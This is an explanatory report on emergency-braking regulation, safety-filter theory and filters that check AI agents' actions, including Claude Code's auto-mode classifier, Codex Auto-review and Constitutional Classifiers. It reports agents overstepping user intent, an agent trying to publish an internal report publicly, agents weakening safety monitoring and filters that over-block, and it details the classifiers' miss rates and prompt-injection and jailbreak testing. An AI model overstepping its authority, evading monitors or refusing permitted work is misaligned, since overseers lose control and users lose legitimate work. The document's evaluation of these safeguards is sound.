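- stopping distance if AEB raises the braking to 8 m/s² = 27.8²/16 ≈ 48 m

With only the driver braking, the car would hit the stationary car at about 66 km/h. With AEB, it stops 8 metres short. These tests fit SAE's account of the driver's role well, because the driver is still supposed to brake and AEB makes up for braking too gently. At 80 km/h and below, the car also has to stop without any help from the driver.

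### False alarms and the off switch

FMVSS 127 includes two tests for unwanted braking, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. In both tests, AEB must add less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver.

These tests are easy to pass. A car that braked for two seconds at just under 0.25 g would lose about 17 km/h for no reason and still pass. The tests are also a poor guide to how often a car will brake needlessly on real roads, where the triggers are more varied and a false alarm may come once in many thousands of miles. In its 2024 rule, NHTSA discussed two alternatives to these tests, documentation of the manufacturer's process and a requirement to store data, but the standard contains neither.

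Carmakers may not give drivers an off switch for AEB. The exceptions in the eCFR text are for police vehicles, low-range four-wheel drive, tow mode, and cases where another system in the car would impair the AEB. Read literally, the last exception could cover an arrangement like Uber's in Tempe, where the driving system's radar interfered with the factory AEB's radar, if a carmaker had built it. AEB must be back on whenever the driver restarts the car, with a narrow exception for off-road driving. Unlike cruise control, which drivers engage when they want it, AEB is not left to the driver's choice under this standard.

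UN Regulation 152, which many countries outside the United States apply to cars and vans, is less strict than the American standard. The version the UN adopted in 2019 requires AEB to operate from 10 to 60 km/h and to avoid hitting a stationary car at up to about 40 km/h. Between 40 and 60 km/h, it allows a collision at reduced speed. It also allows an off switch if AEB comes back on the next time the driver starts the car. Neither standard assigns AEB a driving automation level.

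### A deadline that may move to 2031

As of December 2026, FMVSS 127 is law, but carmakers don't have to comply until 1 September 2029. Small manufacturers have another year.

In June 2024, several manufacturers and the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the braking standard. In November, NHTSA granted parts of the petitions but left the standard largely unchanged. The Alliance sued in January 2025, calling the rule "practically impossible with available technology" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Three days later, the new Trump administration ordered a review of pending rules, and in February the court paused the case at the government's request. It was still paused in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm's account of the dispute (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

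On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, despite the agency's headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal is published. The proposal would also clarify how much test speeds may vary and add procedures for checking that AEB detects its own malfunctions.

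NHTSA's reason is that AEB in 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speeds and in low light in preliminary tests. In 2024 the agency was more optimistic because many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided the target in its tests. AAA's results partly support the carmakers, since one 2024 model neither warned nor braked in two attempts at 55 mph. However, the Alliance's complaint about stopping from 62 mph is less persuasive than it sounds, because the driver also brakes in that test.

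Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reported that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group found it especially puzzling because the same department is speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking.

NHTSA has also asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking, and a stricter standard could make these problems worse. To stop from 80 km/h at 8 m/s² without the driver braking, a car has to start braking 1.4 seconds before it would hit the obstacle at its current speed. At that point, an attentive driver might still be about to steer around it. A manufacturer that makes its AEB brake earlier to be sure of passing the test will probably also get more unnecessary stops.

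### Which crashes carmakers must report

NHTSA's other instrument, the Standing General Order, collects information about crashes. The agency first issued it in 2021, and the current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies to the manufacturers and operators it lists, which face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day if they don't report.

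A crash falls under the order if a Level 2 system or an automated driving system (ADS) was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to its end. The reporting deadline depends on the system's level and what happened in the crash.

| What was engaged | Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Vehicle towed away, none of the outcomes at left | Only property damage |
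|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, though AEB may have braked | No report | No report | No report |
| Level 1 | No report | No report | No report |
| Level 2 | Within 5 days | No report | No report |
| Levels 3 to 5 (ADS) | Within 5 days | Within 5 days | Monthly, in most cases |

The order doesn't mention AEB, so the first row follows from the order's definitions. It defines "Advanced Driver Assistance System" as a Level 1 or Level 2 system, although carmakers and researchers routinely use the term for AEB too.

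Suppose a woman is driving her car herself when its AEB misidentifies a shadow as an obstacle and brakes hard. The car behind hits hers, and its airbags go off. The order doesn't require her car's manufacturer to report the crash. It would if she had switched off a Level 2 feature 20 seconds earlier, even though that feature had nothing to do with the braking. The order counts a vehicle as involved if its braking contributed to another vehicle's collision, so it covers this kind of crash well once a Level 2 feature or an ADS brings the crash into scope.

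The reports will therefore include some AEB failures, but only those that occurred while another feature was in use. Nobody could use the reports to estimate how often AEB brakes needlessly during manual driving.

The order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA has announced a plan to make the reporting requirements permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. In May 2026, the agency was seeking approval to collect the reports for three more years.

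### How needless braking comes to light

Vehicle defect law still covers faults in AEB. NHTSA can investigate these faults, and a manufacturer has to recall cars with a safety defect. But the agency has to learn about the faults some other way.

One source is the early-warning reports that manufacturers file under older rules. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, its justification for continuing the order, explains why these reports were inadequate for Level 2 systems and ADSs. Manufacturers file them only once a quarter, they don't have to include a death unless someone has already alleged a defect, and many crashes never appear. These weaknesses also matter for AEB, because the order doesn't correct them there.

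Drivers are another source. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after owners complained that the cars had braked with nothing in the way. In April 2024 it moved the investigation to a more detailed stage and widened it to about 3 million cars. Complaints can reveal a pattern like this, but they depend on owners recognising a fault and reporting it. They are also a poor guide to how common the fault is, because news coverage can prompt more complaints even if the cars haven't changed.

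In two crashes in April 2024, motorcycles hit Zoox test cars that had braked needlessly. Zoox had to report both because an ADS was driving, and the version of the order then in force required a report of every ADS crash. Needless braking by an ordinary car with AEB is just as dangerous for a motorcyclist behind it, but NHTSA may not learn of it until somebody complains.

### Is J3016 to blame?

The German researchers' complaint that AEB lacks visibility because it has no level seems to apply here. SAE's best reply is that J3016 is a voluntary description that imposes no requirements. SAE didn't tell NHTSA to collect crash reports by level, and NHTSA was able to regulate AEB with a one-sentence definition.

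That reply is mostly right, and the order's treatment of Level 1 supports it. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1, but a crash with only adaptive cruise control engaged doesn't trigger a report either. Moving AEB to Level 1, as some people had proposed before the German researchers rejected the idea, would therefore not have changed which crashes must be reported under the order.

J3016 still matters, because the order states that its Level 2 "means the same as and is coterminous with" SAE's definition. SAE's description therefore now decides who has a legal duty under the order. NHTSA justifies the order's scope by arguing that the systems it covers "fundamentally alter the task of driving", which is close to SAE's reason for giving them levels and leaving AEB out. This is a sensible test for which new technologies need close attention, but it is less suitable for deciding which braking faults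 should be reported, because the danger to the car behind doesn't depend on whether the driver's role has changed.

There is a practical case for leaving AEB out of the current order. Nearly every new car has AEB, and American police recorded almost 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019. If every crash of a car with AEB required a report, the few that revealed a fault would be hard to find. Even if reports were required only when AEB had braked, many would cover crashes in which it worked properly and softened the impact.

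A narrower trigger could work, requiring a report only when AEB braked and another vehicle then hit the car from behind. Some of those stops would be justified, but there would be far fewer reports. Manufacturers would need a record of when AEB braked, which the data-storage requirement that NHTSA discussed in 2024 might have provided. This trigger would not require giving AEB a driving automation level.

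Using SAE's levels in law also makes the uncertain boundary between lane keeping assistance and lane centring more important. A car that combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring is at Level 2, so its manufacturer has to report serious crashes. If the manufacturer designs and describes the steering function as lane keeping assistance, the combination is only Level 1 and the duty doesn't apply. Two manufacturers whose borderline systems steer almost identically could therefore have different reporting duties because their intentions differed.

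## Safety filters that block or correct a machine's actions

AEB is a type of safety filter, which may check the commands of a person or a machine. Control engineers have built such filters for cars, aircraft and legged robots, and researchers now build similar ones for AI agents. AEB both acts briefly and takes over little of the driving task, and the theory of safety filters helps to distinguish these two properties.

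*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter as having a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme. The monitor checks whether a proposed action keeps the machine safe. The fallback policy supplies safe actions, and the intervention scheme overrides the proposed action when it fails the monitor's check. In AEB, the time-to-collision calculation is roughly the monitor, and hard braking is the fallback.

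### The closest permitted command

Many filters don't switch to a fixed fallback. They look for the permitted command closest to the proposed one, by solving this problem at every control cycle:

- choose u from U to minimise ‖u − u_d‖²
- subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

| Symbol | Meaning | Robot approaching a wall |
|---|---|---|
| x | The machine's state | Its distance d from the wall |
| u_d | The command the main controller proposes | 1 m/s towards the wall |
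| u | The command the filter passes on | The robot's actual speed towards the wall |
| U | The commands the machine can carry out | Any speed |
| h(x) | The safety margin, which is negative when the machine is outside its safe region | d |
| ḣ(x, u) | How fast the margin changes under command u | −u |
| α | A function that is zero at zero margin and rises with the margin | 0.5 per second × d |

The first line keeps the change to the command as small as possible. The second line limits how fast the margin may shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller. If the proposed command already meets this limit, the filter passes it on unchanged.

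For the robot, the condition becomes −u ≥ −0.5d, so its speed may not exceed 0.5 per second times its distance from the wall. The filter therefore passes on either 1 m/s or 0.5d, whichever is lower. Beyond 2 metres the cap is above 1 m/s and the filter does nothing. From there on:

- distance after t seconds = 2e^(−0.5t) metres
- time to go from 2 m to 0.5 m = ln(2/0.5)/0.5 ≈ 2.8 s

Without the filter, the robot would cover the same 1.5 metres in 1.5 seconds and hit the wall half a second later. The filter slows it to 0.25 m/s by the time it is half a metre away. Ten seconds after passing the 2-metre mark, the robot is 1.3 cm from the wall and still creeping forward. The main controller is still commanding 1 m/s, so the filter is still limiting the robot's speed.

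Finding a suitable h is the hard part in practice, because the margin has to allow for the machine's ability to stop or turn. In a race-track example from Wang and colleagues, the safe region shrinks away from the track's edges as the car goes faster. The wall example avoids this problem by assuming the robot can change speed instantly, though it never has to decelerate at more than 0.5 m/s².

The closest safe command can still be very different from the original. The standard definition of a safety filter sets no limit on how far it may alter a command, as *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) points out. In *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026) simulate an object that must stay 3 metres from a reference point but starts 2 metres from it. The main controller commands 1 m/s towards the point, and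 their formula sends the object away from it at 3 m/s.

### How long the filter acts

The same filter can act for ever, for a moment or not at all, depending on the controller it guards.

| What the main controller does | How long the filter acts |
|---|---|
| Commands 1 m/s towards the wall throughout | From 2 m onwards, without end |
| Turns away half a second after passing 2 m | 0.5 s |
| Slows down by itself, to 0.4 per second times the distance | Never |

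An engineer can't tell which row applies from the filter's code alone. Guaranteeing that interventions will be brief also requires knowing something about the main controller. *Advanced safety filter* gives one set of conditions for this guarantee. The filter must stay inactive inside a defined region and must bring the machine back to that region in finite time. The main controller must then be able to keep the machine there without the filter's help. A controller that always pushes the machine towards the wall fails this last condition.

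Counting a filter's interventions isn't enough to tell whether it acts only momentarily. Wang and colleagues also describe a filter that leaves every command alone until the machine reaches the edge of its safe region, then switches fully to the fallback. If the main controller heads for the edge again each time the filter moves the machine back, the two can alternate rapidly. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) calls this chattering. Each correction is brief, but the series lasts as long as the controller keeps heading for the edge, much like the 22 steering corrections on the long bend.

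The length of an intervention is also a poor guide to how much control a human driver feels they have lost. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared a filter that intervenes at the last moment with one that makes small corrections earlier, using 83 people in a racing simulator. Drivers reported feeling more in control with the earlier, smoother corrections, and the cars were at least as safe.

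### Whose job is it to avoid the wall?

Under SAE's definition, the wall filter's action isn't "sustained" even when it lasts for minutes, because the filter doesn't change the robot's speed when no wall is near. But within 2 metres of a wall, the filter completely determines the speed, so the robot would move the same way whether the main controller commanded 1 m/s or 5 m/s.

SAE's argument about roles works better here, but its result depends on the design. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (Krstic, 2021) describes an arrangement in which one designer builds the main controller as if there were no constraints, and a second designer, who alone knows where the unsafe region is, adds the filter. Only the filter is then responsible for avoiding that region, whereas a driver whose car has AEB is still supposed to avoid obstacles. SAE's reasoning about AEB therefore applies to a filter only if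 the main controller is also responsible for avoiding the unsafe region.

A designer could even use the filter to dock the robot, by commanding 1 m/s and relying on the cap to bring it gently up to the wall. In *Finite- and Fixed-Time Nonovershooting Stabilizers and Safety Filters by Homogeneous Feedback*, Polyakov and Krstic (2022) develop control laws that can each bring a machine to the edge of its safe region without overshooting, or override another controller that would cross the edge. The two uses might look the same in a recording of the motion, but SAE's practice of classifying by design would distinguish them. That seems right here, because a filter used for docking performs part of the planned task.

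### Four responses to an agent's command

The formula is hard to apply to an agent that runs commands and sends messages. A speed of 0.9 m/s is close to 1 m/s, but there is no obvious way to measure how close two emails are. Filters for software agents therefore use a few distinct responses. Suppose an agent tidying a software project proposes a command that would delete the developer's settings along with old build files.

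| Response | What happens to the deletion | Who chooses the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Block | It doesn't run | The agent |
| Rewrite | A narrower deletion runs instead | The filter |
| Send feedback | It doesn't run, and the agent receives an explanation | The agent, with guidance |
| Ask | It waits | A person |

Many systems combine these responses. For example, *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) lists three options for its monitor: blocking an action, sending feedback (a warning or a safer alternative) and asking a person.

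### What a filter can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a filter can enforce if it must decide before each irreversible action, prevent every violation, and leave compliant sequences of actions unchanged. Ray proves that such a filter can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite step that the filter can recognise from the actions so far. Theorists call such a rule a safety property.

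A filter can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient by blocking any transfer that would exceed it. It can't reliably enforce the rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation", because the agent could still confirm no matter how much time has passed. If the filter allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that was about to comply.

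A more powerful mechanism, the edit automaton, can enforce the confirmation rule by holding the payment until the agent confirms, then releasing both the payment and the confirmation. But a filter that does this controls when the payment goes out, so it has started to schedule the agent's work.

Ray also proves that a filter that can substitute actions can't enforce a wider range of rules than one that can only block them. Under Ray's assumptions, anything substitution adds beyond blocking therefore contributes to the task, by letting the agent continue its work. This is a good theoretical reason to treat the two responses differently.

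One of those assumptions is that blocking an action has no outside effect, which is reasonable for an unsent email but not for a moving car. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that refuses to steer as its car approaches an obstacle can cause a crash by doing nothing. A filter on that agent has to supply an action of its own, as AEB does when it brakes.

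The theorem also assumes that the filter judges each action correctly. A rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, for example, depends on recognising personal data. Ray's tests of 23 AI judges show that limiting missed violations can mean blocking many acceptable instructions. When Ray set thresholds to keep missed violations to 5%, every judge had to block everything. This was partly because the test set had only 35 violations, and the half used to set the thresholds was too few for the method to guarantee 5%. At a 10% target, one judge missed only 1% of violations but wrongly blocked 78% of acceptable instructions.

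### Blocking still influences the agent

A filter that only blocks is the most like AEB, since it leaves the agent to find another way to do the task. The block may still change what the agent does next. Ray reran an agent through 949 episodes that tested whether attackers could hijack it. A strict filter cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 but blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without that filter and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes those five successes to how the agent responded to being blocked, though chance could explain some of them if the agent's output varied between runs.

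By SAE's reasoning, even the strict filter performs no part of the task, because the agent still proposes every action. But an intervention rate of 78% is far from occasional, and describing the agent's autonomy without mentioning the filter would mislead readers about what the agent can do.

Whether a filter resembles emergency braking also depends on what it blocks. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests filters that label each action of a computer-using agent as allowed, unsafe or unrelated to the user's request. Actions labeled "unrelated" are harmless, so a filter that blocks them is keeping the agent on task, which is closer to supervision than to emergency braking. Without a filter, the agent completed 28 of 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. The best filter reduced the unsafe completions only to 15 and left the safe ones at 28.

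Some hazards develop over several steps. An agent may read a confidential file, summarise it and email the summary outside the company, though no single step looks dangerous. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor keeps a running record of the data and tools an agent has used and estimates the chance of a violation within the next few steps. It flagged 36 of the 38 test runs that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps before the violation. It also flagged 4 of the 34 runs that didn't end in one. An AI judge that saw one step at a time caught 20 of the 38. The comparison is biased towards the monitor because the researchers used much the same rules to label the runs and to build it.

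Intervening 3.7 steps early is like responding to the German scheme's "abstract hazard", where something is going wrong but no collision is imminent. Intervening that early also restricts the agent more. Stopping the email prevents the leak, whereas stopping the agent from reading the file rules out every plan that needs the file, including harmless ones.

### Rewriting the action

A rewriting filter determines what the machine does next, at least for one step. Pandya and colleagues built a filter of this kind, ReGuard, for language-model agents, including one that steers a simulated car past obstacles. When ReGuard predicts that the agent's steering will lead to a crash, it replaces that steering with its own. The researchers compared ReGuard with a filter that stopped the simulation when it detected danger. The stopping filter had the fewest failures, but cars using it reached their goal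 no more often than cars with no filter.

ReGuard's recovery policy can also drive the car without the agent. When the policy chose every action, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs, more than with any of the off-the-shelf models the researchers tested. So ReGuard could in principle do anything from correcting one bad turn to driving the whole route.

Pandya and colleagues note that a strong filter has to intervene often when it guards a weak agent. A developer who knows this and pairs ReGuard with a poor driving agent is relying on the filter for ordinary steering. The filter then performs part of the driving task by design, even if the developer documents it as a safety layer. If it guards a competent agent and corrects one turn in a thousand, it is closely comparable to AEB.

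### Sending feedback

Feedback filters leave the choice to the agent but give it information that can influence that choice. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent receives feedback that its action may be harmful or may not match the user's request. It must then either refuse or propose a revised action, which the filter also checks. The feedback doesn't specify how serious the problem is, so the agent has to judge that.

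Other filters help more directly with the task. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) checks whether an agent's calls to software tools are correct and necessary, and its feedback can point out ordinary mistakes such as a missing user ID. This is debugging, which would be part of the job if a human colleague did it. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that stopping an agent when an attack is detected noticeably reduces the number of legitimate tasks completed, while feedback guides the agent towards finishing them. That improvement comes from the filter's contribution to the work.

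The fewer choices a feedback filter's message leaves open, the more the filter contributes to what the agent does next. "This path is outside the project" rules out one action, but "Delete only the build folder" comes close to rewriting the action, because an obedient agent will do exactly that.

Pandya and colleagues tested something close to the second kind. Their system, ReGuard, advised a language model driving in a simulation whenever its intended action looked unsafe, and the researchers supplied the correct steering action to include in the advice. ReGuard intervened in 62% of time steps with one driver, whose safe arrivals rose from 45% to 64%. With another driver, which heeded only urgent-sounding advice, it intervened in 72% of time steps, and safe arrivals rose from 26% to 42%. SAE would presumably treat such advice as a warning, since the driver still steers, but a system that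 supplies the correct action most of the time is also planning the manoeuvres.

### Asking a person

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a filter that follows written rules to allow each command, deny it or ask the user what to do. It lets an agent read files in the current project, denies access to passwords and keys, and asks the user about many kinds of deletion before they run. *GuardianAgentBench* asks a person only after the agent has used up its retries, and sends them the full history of the attempts.

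AgentWall gave the intended answer in 13 of 14 test cases. In the other, it should have asked the user whether to allow a command that deletes a temporary folder, but it denied the command because a rule against wiping the whole disk also matched the folder's path. Aravind calls this a precision issue and not a safety failure, which is fair because denying the command deleted nothing, but it did take a decision away from the user.

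A safety filter that allows a command can also take a decision away from a person, but only if a person used to approve such commands. If the agent already ran them without approval, allowing one doesn't change anyone's role.

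## Classifiers that stand in for a person's approval of an AI agent's actions

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to stop and ask its user to approve or reject every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the requests, because most commands are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans, so they did object when a decision seemed worth their time. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission prompts.

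Auto mode, which Anthropic released in March 2026, sends the requests to a permission classifier instead. In August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*.

### How a command gets approved

Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order:

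1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, deny it or require a prompt.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions. Users can check such edits afterwards.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier is a separate language model. Anthropic designed it to work from the user's messages and the agent's actions, without the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and an attacker might have planted instructions in a web page.

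The classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the results of its actions, so if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. When Anthropic tried including the messages and results, the classifier did worse on dangerous actions. When the classifier received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

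The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding.

Some rules are absolute, such as the rule that the classifier should never let the agent send private code or passwords to an outside destination. Other rules cover destructive actions that a user may legitimately want, and Anthropic lets an explicit request override those. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared copy of the code's history, but "force-push this branch" does. The classifier therefore has to judge what the user meant as well as what the command would do.

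### After a block

When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives a reason, often just the name of the rule, and looks for a safer way to do the task. The user gets a notification and can tell the agent to try the blocked action again.

In one case at Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do next.

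If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the agent goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves one. The user also gets a prompt when one of their own rules calls for it, when a tool requires their confirmation, and the first time the agent reads a file outside the project folder.

If the agent is running unattended, there may be nobody to answer. In March, Anthropic ended such runs when they reached the limit on blocked actions. Under the current documentation, Anthropic still prevents the blocked action but lets the agent continue. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight is therefore relying on the classifier past the point where a person would have been called in during the day.

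### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

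The second stage removes about 95% of the needless blocks, but it also more than doubles the number of dangerous actions that get through. Designers of emergency braking must also trade off false alarms against missed hazards.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use, but also the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

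In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed most of the unsafe actions.

### People against the classifier

For its August announcement, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands.

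| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, rejecting about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

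This is good evidence that people are poor at checking a long series of mostly harmless requests, but weaker evidence about developers working on their own projects, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. The planted commands also suited the classifier, because they were clearly dangerous and its known weakness is judging whether a user agreed to something. In March, Anthropic had written that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

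Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Because they cover only flagged sessions, these percentages don't measure how often harm occurs in either mode. Users also chose their mode, possibly according to the task.

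The classifier has improved since its release. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks in a two-week pilot. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work.

### Four hundred requests

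Suppose an agent makes 400 requests that would each have produced an approval prompt, of which 390 are harmless and ten are dangerous. A normal session would probably have far fewer than ten dangerous requests, but the number keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Who checks | Requests a person reviews | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A person who performs like the testers | 400 | Not measured | 8.6 |
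| Auto mode, missing 17% | Usually 0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Auto mode, missing 11% as in the testers' study | Usually 0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Auto mode would block about ten requests here, below the limit of 20, so a person would get a prompt only if three blocks came in a row or another rule required one.

If one request in 400 is dangerous and the miss rate is 17%, a dangerous request would get through about once in every 2,400 requests, or once every six days for a developer whose agent makes 400 requests a day. The tester-like reviewer would let one through on most days.

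The rate of needless blocks could be higher than the table shows. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 real actions included file reads and project edits, which never reach the classifier. If they were included, the error rate among the actions the classifier checked would be above 0.4%.

The table also leaves out people's rejections of harmless commands. A user who rejects 3% of requests turns down 12 of the 400. If they catch only one or two of the dangerous ones, the other ten or so rejections are of harmless commands. Some of those users presumably wanted the work done differently. A classifier that looks for danger won't block a command because the agent's approach is clumsy, so the user has to notice that later.

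### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It used to ask the user whenever it needed to go outside those limits. With Auto-review on, a second agent answers those requests instead.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

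- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven.
- After four of the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue.
- After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

Under Auto-review, a person answers three requests instead of 720. In a session of 400 actions of all kinds, they would get about 29 prompts under manual approval and have a one-in-eight chance of getting a single prompt under Auto-review.

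The Codex reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature, the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, and can look up more information. This should help with cases like job abc123, but it also exposes the reviewer to material that Anthropic deliberately keeps from its classifier. The two companies haven't published results on a shared set of ordinary sessions, so it is hard to say which design is better.

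OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions, and 99.3% of artificial cases with planted instructions meant to make the agent run harmful code or leak data. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The last figure measures agreement with users, so some of it could reflect shared mistakes if users were approving requests without reading them.

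One outside evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, covered both products. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which an attacker used outside content to try to take control of the agent. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

The comparison is a weak test of Anthropic's classifier, because Anthropic's models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks without auto mode. It is a better test of OpenAI's feature. Without the sandbox and reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, and OpenAI's safeguards stopped about seven in ten of those. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

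Neither company presents its classifier as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't designed to catch a model that strategically hides its intentions. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

### A classifier that replaces nobody's approval

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also stop an AI system before it does something harmful, but they check the content of conversations. Anthropic uses them mainly to prevent its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making certain banned chemicals.

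*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version with published figures for refusals and computing overhead. This version also has two stages. A small detector examines the numbers the model computes internally while it writes a reply. This adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute those numbers anyway. The detector sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. A weighted combination of their scores then determines whether the reply stops.

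| Version | Share of real traffic refused | Extra computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 2025 | 0.38% | 23.7% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | 0.05% | About 1% |

The figures on the classifiers' drawbacks come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. To measure the refusal rate, the researchers ran the new system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. They used a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system's verdicts are recorded without affecting users.

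Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system would refuse. Some of the refused queries were probably harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals may be lower. The improvement also looks smaller when compared with more recent versions. An intermediate design refused only 0.036% of traffic, though it used about eight times as much compute as the final one.

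Cunningham and colleagues tested the final system for more than 1,700 hours. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

These refusal rates can't be compared directly with auto mode's 0.4%. They are measured per chatbot conversation, while auto mode's rate is measured per agent action, and a single task can involve hundreds of actions.

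They also don't describe every later Claude model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

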